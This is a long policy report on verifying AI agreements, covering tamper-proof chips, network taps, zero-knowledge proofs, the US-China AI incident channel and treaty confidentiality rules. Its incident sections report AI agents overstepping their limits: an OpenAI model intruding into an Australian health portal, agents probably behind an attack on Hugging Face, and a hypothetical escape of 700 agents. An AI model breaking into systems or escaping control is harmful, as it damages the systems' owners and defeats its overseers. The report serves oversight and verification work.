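In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, whose design anyone could inspect. Everything going in or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so a developer could not run a job undetected. Guarantee processors in many enclosures could combine their records and sign a single claim, such as that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP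 to train, without revealing the exact figure. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key and, if the parties wished, permanently disable the AI chip.

The same device could also enforce the rules. It could block a training run above the limit, or stop the AI chip from working unless its owner installed a firmware update about every three months. A group of states could jointly control the rules. Many governments that might accept monitoring would presumably refuse to let foreigners shut off their computers, but the design works without enforcement.

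*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, assumes that the United States and China will never both trust the same complex chip. It notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In its design, each state relies on its own devices, and both states watch the cables between them.

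The verifier would tap the optical fibres that lead in and out of a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips. The tap would hash all the traffic and send out only the hashes. A splitter, which is little more than fused glass, would give the developer a copy of the outgoing signal. The developer could compute the same hashes and confirm that the tap was sending nothing else.

A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing of its signals. To prevent this, the developer would pass the signals through a relay that re-sends them on its own schedule. A second splitter would let the verifier confirm that the relay had not altered the hashes.

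The verifier would pick some hashes, and the developer would supply the original data to a guarded room in its own building. The room would hold three small clusters, one trusted by the inspected state, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster would re-run the work, and no answer would leave the room unless all three agreed. If they found nothing wrong, the answer would list only the hashes they had checked.

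The clusters could use fast AI chips that nobody trusts. A small, trusted device would give these chips the inputs but withhold the developer's claimed result. A sabotaged chip could not fake a match because it would not have the claimed result.

Since the tap produces the hashes, the developer cannot leave traffic out. Work that never crosses a tap could still go unrecorded, so the draft adds an optional test of whether a machine has room for a secret model. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random data and then asks for random pieces of it back. If the right pieces arrive within a very short time, the memory was full of the verifier's data. The test would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the disks. The draft leaves the search for hidden data centres to other methods.

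| | Six layers | Guarantee processors | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | Results of agreed tests; who owns large clusters; what staff disclose | Signed claims such as "less than 10²⁶ FLOP" | Hashes of all traffic, and which samples passed |
| What both sides must trust | Varies by layer | The shared chip design, its supply chain and the enclosure | Simple optical parts, inspections and guards |
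| What is still missing | Chips that withstand states; sensors and software to interpret them; secured clusters | Enclosures that withstand states; a finished guarantee processor | Purpose-built taps and relays; shielding; a procedure for false alarms |
| Timing | Pilots, then tests by expert attackers, then manufacture | Key parts possible "in the coming years" | Installation within weeks or months is a requirement |

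With any of these designs, the monitoring store could hold hashes and test results instead of usage logs, so someone who stole its contents would get very little. The developer would still have to keep the original logs safe until the secretariat no longer needed them.

### How long would it take?

The "weeks or months" in the network-tap draft is a target for installing the system, not a forecast of when it will be ready. For example, nobody has yet built a suitably simple and secure version of the relay it needs, and engineers are still testing whether splitters work on the fastest data-centre cables.

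Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones may have to compromise on security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop of security and policy researchers, lists resistance to physical attacks by states among the open problems.

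In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the new features. If serious work began now, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Putting the hardware in every chip is practical because so few companies dominate chip manufacturing, and that may no longer be true by then.

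More money might shorten the development time. Baker and colleagues found that funders granted $4.1 million for research on flexible guarantees in 2024 and announced another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Both sums are small, since either would buy at most a few hundred H100 chips.

Lowering the security standard would also help. Ansari argues that the hardware should be tamper-evident, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, instead of tamper-proof. The enclosure would then only have to show the next inspector that somebody had broken in, rather than keep a state out. This seems much more realistic, but it requires regular visits by inspectors, which sealed hardware was partly supposed to replace.

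### False alarms and training runs

Besides policing a FLOP threshold, the network-tap draft aims to detect forbidden uses of approved models, such as covert influence campaigns. It suggests that AI inspectors inside the sealed room could judge the sampled records. Commenters objected that these inspectors would make mistakes, and that a cheat could hide among the false alarms.

An AI inspector that checks 300 records a day and wrongly flags one honest record in 1,000 would raise about 110 false alarms a year. If a state then began misusing one record in 1,000, the number of alarms would roughly double, and the real ones would look the same as the false ones. Investigating them would mean revealing more data, but if they were ignored, the state would learn that it could continue. This would be less of a problem for a rule about the size of training runs, which leaves much less to judgement.

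However, training is also harder to re-run. One commenter argued that exact repetition would require all the software in the data centre to behave identically each time, which would slow down honest work as well. The draft's author replied that exact repetition is already normal for finished models, as long as the developer records details such as the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. The commenter accepted this for finished models but not for training. The author suggests starting with finished models and auditing newly trained ones afterwards, until methods for checking training are ready. A monitoring store built to confirm that nobody exceeded a training threshold would need those methods, which are not ready yet.

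### Proof without a sealed machine

A zero-knowledge proof might remove the need for a sealed machine. It lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Repeated correct answers therefore convince the friend that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

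Software turns an AI model's calculation into a huge set of equations, and the developer proves that it knows hidden numbers that satisfy them. The developer could show, for example, that a model with a certain hash produced a certain output, while keeping the model secret. Most current methods still reveal the model's basic structure, such as its number of layers. The verifier doesn't need a device that handles the developer's data, so it does not matter who holds the machine.

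The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites a 2024 system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself would take about a third of a second with the chip at half speed, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long.

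Nobody appears to have published how much computing it would take to prove a whole frontier training run, but a rough estimate is possible. In zkLLM's tests, proving time grew more slowly than model size. If that trend held for a model 100 times larger, the proof would take about 240 times as long as the pass. At that ratio, proving every step of the earlier four-month run on 100,000 H100s would take about 24 million chips another four months. Training also involves more complicated steps than running a model, so the real amount could be higher.

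Sampling makes proofs practical for finished models. In the draft's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day with a model of 13 billion parameters. Another 100 chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests each day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. Nearly five million requests a day could still break them, which might be enough for a serious influence campaign but would be a small share of the computing.

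These proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proven result can differ slightly from what the chip produced. Researchers have not yet found a practical way to reproduce the chip's exact rounding inside a proof.

Proofs that needed less computing would still not cover every check, because some checks depend on more than calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks that consult an outside source, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. It proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for all such checks, even if the verifier spends much longer on the check than the original calculation took.

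Their example is a company that claims its secret molecule has passed a series of laboratory tests. To rule out invented data, the verifier has to ask the laboratory about that molecule, which reveals it. The result rules out a universal method, but particular checks may still be possible.

Chiesa and colleagues also propose a workaround in which the laboratory signs each of its answers. The company can then prove that it holds genuine signed answers supporting its claim, without showing them to the verifier. The verifier has to trust the laboratory to sign only true results and to protect its signing key.

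A developer might one day prove, in zero knowledge, that its declared jobs account for all the electricity its data centre used. But the proof would be only as reliable as the power meter that signed the readings, and the meter would be inside the developer's building.

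## How can AI incidents be reported quickly without exposing secrets?

Most records in a monitoring store are not urgent. A secretariat can round a chip count, withhold it for six months or check it inside a sealed machine, usually without harming anyone. But a warning that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network is of little use a week late. Its details are also hard to withhold, because other hospitals need to know which system is affected before they can protect their own.

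A full report would also help attackers until engineers fix the weakness it describes. The people who know most about an incident often caused it, so reporting it honestly may mean admitting to carelessness or even a crime. Pooled statistics on past incidents avoid some of these problems, but they come too late to warn anyone.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese official He Lifeng in New York. The system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the talks on the system left out chip export controls.

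Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at their Washington summit later that week. In its statement, the White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", with SI short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry used almost the same words but kept "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

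The November statements added little. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

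Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, although VOA found no mention of this in any written statement. None of these accounts specifies a threshold for alerts, what they should contain or what the recipient may do with them.

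Outside experts disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's test would produce fewer alerts, but it might delay a warning until the damage was obvious.

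The channel's most valuable use may be to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either government could currently reassure the other if AI agents got into its sensitive infrastructure. A government could also call a deliberate attack an accident, so an apology would prove little. The alert would be more convincing, without revealing how the model works, if it included facts the recipient could check in its own logs, such as the accounts the agent used and the minute its operator shut it down.

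Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A warning is most dangerous when both countries use the flawed software, because the country that receives it could use it to attack the sender. Both countries already collect information about such flaws. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and since 2021 Chinese rules have required suppliers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. A first alert about shared software should therefore include what to disconnect or block but leave out how the agent got in. If either side used an alert to attack the sender, or published it to embarrass the sender, the alerts would probably stop.

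Agreeing on contact points in advance would help, but somebody also has to answer. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

### What the governments do not know

A government can share only the information it has, and Lee and Hedlin argue that leading AI companies in the United States and China do not currently provide the information the channel would need. In the United States, bills that would require incident reports have stalled in Congress. The White House accord with AI companies commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to tell a regulator. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations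 binding.

China has no central body with the necessary expertise. According to Lee and Hedlin, many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. They suggest that China's internet regulator could set the reporting procedures while technical bodies develop the tests.

A legal duty to report incidents would not be enough by itself, because the first person to notice a near miss may be an engineer who fears being blamed for it.

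### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

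In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, arranged for the space agency NASA to run a national reporting system. NASA is easier to confide in because it has no power to punish pilots. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong and puts their name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts can call with questions before they return the strip, and they keep no record of the name. They also remove or generalise details such as dates and airline names before adding the report to a public database. If a hazard is urgent, they can alert the FAA or an airport without saying who reported it.

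The reporter gets limited immunity in return. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the reporter wrote to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years cannot use it.

Removing names protects pilots who report to NASA because it receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and a great many pilots could have written any one of them. It would protect AI companies less well because very few run hundreds of agents at once. A report that 700 agents had escaped from an exercise would point to its source even without a name. Aviation's method is therefore better suited to engineers reporting near misses than to companies reporting major incidents.

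It also suggests that the secretariat's compliance staff should not collect these reports. Engineers would be reluctant to confide in the people who decide whether their employer has broken the agreement. A separate office could receive the reports, remove the identifying details, and warn the others.

### Marking who may pass a warning on

Teams that respond to cyberattacks often have to share a warning before anyone has repaired the weakness. Many of them mark it with the Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of such teams maintains:

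| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A stricter version of the amber label does not allow sharing with clients. Recipients who want to share a warning more widely than its label allows must ask the sender first. Applying a label takes only seconds.

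The risk of a leak rises sharply with the number of recipients. If each recipient had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 per cent with 20 recipients and 87 per cent with 200. The sender can therefore split the warning, marking the technical explanation red for the few people who have to repair the system and the protective steps green for everyone else who runs such a system.

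The labels are not legally binding, however. They work among teams that expect to need one another's help again, and a team that ignores them may stop receiving warnings. An intelligence service that wanted to exploit a weakness would have much less to lose, so a red label would not make it safe to send the explanation to a rival government.

### The Australian health portal

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which handles figures on the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes.

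Companies could release information about an incident in stages. The European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive already requires this for important services such as energy and health. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after the notification.

For the Australian portal, the stages might have looked like this:

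| Stage | What to send | Who gets it | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours | The affected system; when the model entered; the accounts or addresses it used; what to block; whether the model has stopped | The portal's operators and Australia's cybersecurity agency | From everyone else, how the model got in |
| Within weeks | The cause; whether the model reached other systems; a first finding on patient records | Australian authorities, other AI developers and anyone running similar software | Working attack code and details of OpenAI's training methods |
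| After repair | A full account, including mistakes by OpenAI and the portal's operators | The public | Patient data and any weakness that remains elsewhere |

The operators should get more information in the first few hours than anyone else, since they can't close a security gap they don't know about. Other governments running similar software would need the protective steps but could wait for the explanation.

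The public accounts of the case cover much of the first stage, including the system, the month, the kind of exercise and a first finding on patient records. The reports by EconoTimes and VOA do not explain how the model got in, when OpenAI noticed the intrusion or when it told the Australian government. Those two dates are needed to judge whether the warning was quick enough. "No evidence" of access to patient records is also weaker than proof that nobody saw them, so a first notice should list which logs investigators have checked and which they have not.

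The US-China channel would not have covered this case because Australia is not part of it. A monitoring store with more members could send the same warning to all of them.

The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

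If the reporting deadline started when a developer discovered an incident, developers could easily comply by not looking very hard for incidents. An agreement would also have to require developers to monitor their AI agents and keep the logs, and victims would need a way to report an attack without knowing who was behind it.

### Would protection shield negligent firms?

Limited immunity could encourage carelessness. A company might cut corners on security, report each break-in promptly and avoid any penalty. Secrecy would make this worse if it kept customers and courts from learning about the repeated break-ins.

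Defenders of aviation's voluntary reporting system can argue that it excuses little. Pilots who file reports are not protected for deliberate acts or accidents, and the FAA can still investigate using evidence from elsewhere. Without the penalty waiver, the FAA might never hear about many pilots' mistakes, so removing it would lead to few additional penalties. The waiver's benefit is hard to measure, though, because voluntary reports do not show how often a mistake happens.

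The reply is weaker for companies. A careless pilot risks dying in the crash, but other people may bear most of the damage an AI company causes. Aviation has a separate programme that lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing their own violations and fixing them, and it has failed badly at least once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure but let the planes keep flying, and they made more than 1,400 flights before the airline finished checking them. Several had cracks. The case became public after FAA inspectors complained, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

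An AI agreement could protect engineers who report honest mistakes while giving companies much less protection. A company's prompt report might reduce its fine, but only if the company also stopped the agent and repaired the weakness by a fixed date. Repeated incidents with the same cause would end the protection, and victims could still claim compensation using evidence from their own systems. An outside body would have to check the repair, because the regulator in the Southwest case knew about the danger and did not ground the planes.

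## What legal guarantees would protect company data?

A company that reports its incidents or hands over its training records will want to know what happens if the secretariat leaks them. A legal guarantee would need five parts. It must limit what the secretariat may collect and how anyone may use it. Staff must keep the data confidential, even after they leave. Someone must investigate leaks, and companies harmed by them need a remedy. The data must also be protected from disclosure through courts and public records requests, because a competitor could otherwise get it lawfully.

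### A leak under the chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets the OPCW require only the minimum information it needs. Member states may use the information they receive only for their rights and duties under the treaty. The personal secrecy agreements described earlier end five years after an employee leaves, but the Annex also forbids former employees from disclosing confidential information, with no end date.

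Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, whatever the motive and whether or not it does harm. An employee who ignores the handling rules and creates a clear risk of disclosure also commits a violation, even if no information is disclosed.

Suppose an AI secretariat adopted these rules, and one of its analysts sold a developer's job logs to a competitor. The case would go roughly like this:

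1. **Complaint.** The developer asks its government to complain. The Director-General must investigate any allegation from a member state, but a company has no such right. The Director-General must also act on facts that make a violation reasonable to believe, whoever supplies them.
2. **First review.** The Director-General checks whether there is enough evidence to continue, and may close the case if there isn't.
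3. **Investigation.** The Director-General can interview staff, ask governments how they handled the data, and consult company representatives whom their government has nominated. Meanwhile, the analyst may lose access to files, pay or the right to work.
4. **Report.** The full version sets out whether the leak was deliberate and how much damage it did. It goes only to those directly involved, including the analyst and the government that complained. Other member states can ask for a version without the secrets. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should explain the delay.
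5. **Punishment.** The Director-General disciplines the analyst. One who has already left can receive a written reprimand, a ban on future employment or a cut in benefits.

Staff of international organisations normally have immunity from national courts for their official acts, so an employee who leaked company data could be prosecuted or sued only if that immunity were waived. The OPCW's Director-General can waive it only after a serious breach that caused damage and for which a particular person was responsible, and the employee can appeal. If the waiver stands, a member state still needs a law that covers the leak, and each state decides whether its law applies. If the employee had moved to a country outside the treaty, the Director-General could only encourage that country to act.

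Even if the analyst went to prison, the developer might receive no compensation. The Annex exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff, and the policy leaves compensation by member states to national law or separate agreements. In the earlier example, a competitor that matched the developer's utilisation could save between $54 million and $108 million on a single training run. The developer's own loss might be quite different, but few analysts could repay anything on that scale.

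A member state must also take appropriate legal action if a company in its territory caused a leak or profited from one. This would help if a competitor had acted alone. If the competitor's government had arranged the theft, the Director-General would have to ask that government to cooperate. If it refused, the Director-General could only take the matter to the member states on the Executive Council.

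### The commission with no known cases

A government that is unhappy with the Director-General's report can turn to the Confidentiality Commission, which hears disputes over breaches involving both a member state and the organisation. The Commission can also hear disputes that the full membership refers to it or that two states agree to bring.

It has 20 seats, four for each of five world regions. According to the OPCW, members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The members elected for 2023–25 included citizens of China, Iran, Russia and Ukraine. An AI version would probably need a similar regional spread, and a developer might not want every member to see its evidence.

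The Commission tries mediation first, usually through a panel of five. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding ruling only when two states are in dispute and both consent, so its rules give a state no way to get a binding ruling against the organisation. Companies cannot bring cases to the Commission.

The Commission has probably never decided a dispute. The OPCW (2016) stated that nobody had called on it to resolve one since its creation in 1997. Later evidence is less direct. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, described a mock case in which members would practise conciliation and arbitration, and spoke of their readiness "if called upon". The OPCW (2025) recorded only that the Commission met for three days that May. The public document list on the OPCW's *Confidentiality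 Commission* page includes no rulings, but the list is incomplete.

This record might mean that the OPCW protects its secrets well, or that governments fail to notice leaks or prefer to complain in private. After nearly three decades, it is still unclear whether the Commission could settle a real dispute over a stolen secret.

### Nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's founding statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, summarises the further promises in the agency's model safeguards agreement. The agency may seek only the facility information it needs for verification, and in general may not publish it or pass it on. The inspected state must approve each inspector. If the state asks, inspectors study especially sensitive plant designs on the state's premises,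 much as the OPCW leaves some papers at the plant.

The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, gives inspectors access to more places. In return, a state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, for instance by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still do their job. Article 15 requires the IAEA to have rules on handling secrets, employing staff and dealing with breaches. The IAEA's governing board approves these rules, whereas the chemical weapons treaty includes many such rules in its own text. Internal rules are easier to update, which may also make companies trust them less.

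The nuclear agreements offer more legal recourse than the chemical treaty. Under the model safeguards agreement, a state can claim against the IAEA for damage caused by safeguards, and either side can take most disputes to binding arbitration. The right to claim belongs to the state, however, and no company appears to have won compensation for a leaked secret this way.

Greco reported that alleged misconduct by IAEA staff had been rare and not very significant. He worried more that strict secrecy would prevent the openness that confidence in a treaty depends on. His assessment long predates the IAEA's 2025 claim that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, but his concern about secrecy applies equally to an AI agreement.

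### Regulators in Brussels and California

AI developers already have to give some secrets to regulators. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

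Under Article 78 of the Act, officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. Officials and outside experts who help apply the Act must keep the information confidential. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Article 78 does not mention an international secretariat, so an AI agreement would probably need its own legal basis for sending EU files to the store.

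A developer could sue the EU if one of its institutions leaked the developer's secrets. The EU's treaties require it to compensate people for damage its institutions or staff unlawfully cause, and its courts have enforced this in a case about confidentiality. Stanley Adams had secretly given the Commission evidence that his employer, the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, was breaking competition law. The Commission failed to protect his identity, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay for only half the damage, because the court considered Adams partly responsible. Adams was an informant, not a company with a trade secret, but the same treaty rule would apply to a developer.

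California's SB 53 mainly protects company data from public requests, by exempting developers' incident reports and the summaries of internal risk assessments they must submit from the state's public-records law. Officials can still share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security. Developers may redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

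An AI agreement could usefully copy that last rule, since an inspector could later check whether a developer had hidden only what it claimed to have hidden. But SB 53 has no scheme to compensate a developer whose report leaks.

### Why a company may have nobody to sue

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, and outsiders cannot force them to hand over their files. This would strongly protect a monitoring store's records from a competitor that sued to obtain them, but it would also stop a developer from suing the secretariat after a leak.

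The cholera epidemic in Haiti shows how broad the UN's legal immunity is. UN peacekeepers brought the disease to the country in 2010, and it killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in the United States, arguing that the UN had failed to offer the alternative settlement procedure that its treaty on immunity requires. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that the UN was immune anyway.

Immunity is not always so broad. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that the general American statute gives international organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over their commercial activities. But checking compliance with a treaty is unlikely to count as a commercial activity, and a treaty can grant wider immunity than the statute.

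Immunity does not cover every copy of the data. A national office that collects records for the store would be subject to its own country's courts and public-records laws. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore exempts companies' confidential information from public-records requests, with some exceptions. Each member of an AI agreement would need a similar law.

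### Four ways to pay

One possible remedy is a compensation fund. After the cholera epidemic in Haiti, the UN announced a $400 million programme that relied on voluntary contributions, but governments gave only a small fraction of the money. The international funds for oil spills have worked much better because companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea must pay into them. AI developers could pay a similar levy.

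However, a data leak is harder to see than an oil spill, and a developer would have to prove that the secret leaked from the store and not from its own computers. It would also have to show how much it had lost, which might mean revealing more secrets. Paying a fixed sum for each type of leaked record would remove the need to prove the size of the loss.

The fund would also have to cover a single large breach. Suppose 20 developers were each entitled to $10 million, and each year there was a 5 per cent chance of a breach exposing all of them. The average cost would be only $10 million a year, but the breach would cost $200 million. If the fund had collected $10 million a year for three years before the breach, it could pay each developer only $1.5 million, and member states would have to guarantee the rest.

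Private insurers would face the same problem of many claims at once, and they would have no past losses to base prices on. Many cyber policies also exclude acts of war and some state-backed attacks, yet governments are the most worrying potential thieves of monitoring data. Insurance might cover a leak caused by a careless employee, but it probably wouldn't cover the worst cases.

Arbitration would let a developer bring a claim without its government's permission. The secretariat would agree in advance to accept binding decisions on leaks, giving up part of its immunity. The UN already accepts arbitration in its contracts with suppliers. However, the arbitrators and lawyers would have to see some of the secrets, and a developer that won would still need somebody with enough money to pay the award.

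The home state could also pay the company and then try to recover the money. In a similar arrangement, the American chemical weapons law lets people and companies sue the US government in American courts over harm that OPCW inspectors cause, and makes it government policy to recoup the money. This suits a company because it gets a familiar court and a defendant that can pay.

But some governments would not volunteer to pay for a foreign inspector's mistakes. Responsibility would also be unclear if an American developer rented chips in another country, since each government could refer the developer to the other. The treaty would have to specify which government pays first. The most workable arrangement seems to be to combine this rule with a compulsory levy and binding arbitration between the paying government and the secretariat, though no monitoring treaty has included this combination.

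### Would a written promise be enough?

Between 1995 and 2001, governments tried to negotiate a protocol that would add inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, compared the draft's confidentiality rules with those in the chemical weapons treaty and found that negotiators had generally followed that treaty but added further restrictions.

| Issue | Chemical weapons treaty | Draft biological weapons protocol, February 2000 |
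|---|---|---|
| Personal secrecy agreements | Until five years after leaving | No time limit |
| Staff access to a state's secrets | 30 days' notice to the state | The state could refuse within 30 days |
| Record of who opened confidential files | Not in the Annex | Kept for ten years |
| Route to a confidentiality commission | After the Director-General's investigation | After 60 days of unsuccessful talks |
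| The organisation's own immunity | No liability for breaches by staff | A waiver was possible in one version, but not agreed |

Pearson and Sims thought these additions reflected growing concern about confidentiality. They warned that too many restrictions could hamper the new organisation, but they expected it to cope.

The protocol failed despite the stronger promises. The main association of American drug companies opposed routine visits to its members' plants. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making cheats easier to catch.

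The chemical industry had been more cooperative. Greco describes regular meetings in Geneva between negotiators and company representatives, and joint proposals on verification from the main industry associations in June 1991. Governments also held trial inspections, which helped show where secrets might leak. By the time the treaty was finished, chemical companies had helped shape the inspections and had some idea of what they would involve.

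This comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of the written guarantees. A drug company may have more to lose from a single sample than a chemical company, since a microbe can be the product of years of research. The US government also had its own biodefence secrets and doubted that inspections would work. Chemical companies had another reason to support their treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined.

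Even so, better secrecy clauses did not overcome the drug companies' objection to letting inspectors in. AI developers may react the same way to a secretariat that wants their job logs, however much compensation it promises for leaks. They would have more reason to accept a check that kept the logs in their own building, especially if they had helped design it and first tried it on invented data.

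## Do export controls and data laws forbid the sharing?

A developer that trusted the secretariat might still break the law at home by sending it data. US export controls apply to some information as well as goods, and China restricts which data may leave the country. Neither country wrote its rules with a monitoring store in mind, so it is often unclear how they would apply.

### When information counts as an export

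The US Commerce Department controls exports of goods and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Pentagon reference page, gives the legal definition of "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, operate, install, maintain or repair an item. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* adds that the controls cover technology "required" for products on an official list that includes the most powerful AI chips and the servers built around them. Information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*.

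The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Letting that person read a document or explaining it aloud is enough. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from an American research laboratory, describes this as in effect exporting the technology to the person's country of citizenship.

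Published information is exempt from export controls. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology counts as published once it is available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. A design on the secretariat's public website would qualify. The same design in a report for member states would not, because the members would have to keep it confidential. The access tiers that protect a company's secrets would therefore also keep those secrets subject to export controls.

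Sending an unclassified file is not an export if the sender encrypts it from end to end to an approved standard and nobody deliberately stores it in China, Russia or certain other countries. But the Bureau of Industry and Security counts decryption keys as "access information", and its *§ 734.15 Release* requires the same permission for using them to reveal technology as for exporting it. An American developer could probably store its encrypted files in an archive in Vienna without a licence. The legal problem would begin when officials combined their pieces of a split key and let a foreign analyst read the files.

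### The American rules in December 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It added a control on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced closed models. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, with exemptions for models whose weights are widely available and for closed models weaker than the best of these open models. The 1.56 × 10²⁶ run in the earlier examples would have exceeded the threshold.

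The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but did not formally do so until 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule removes the control on weights, and it targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

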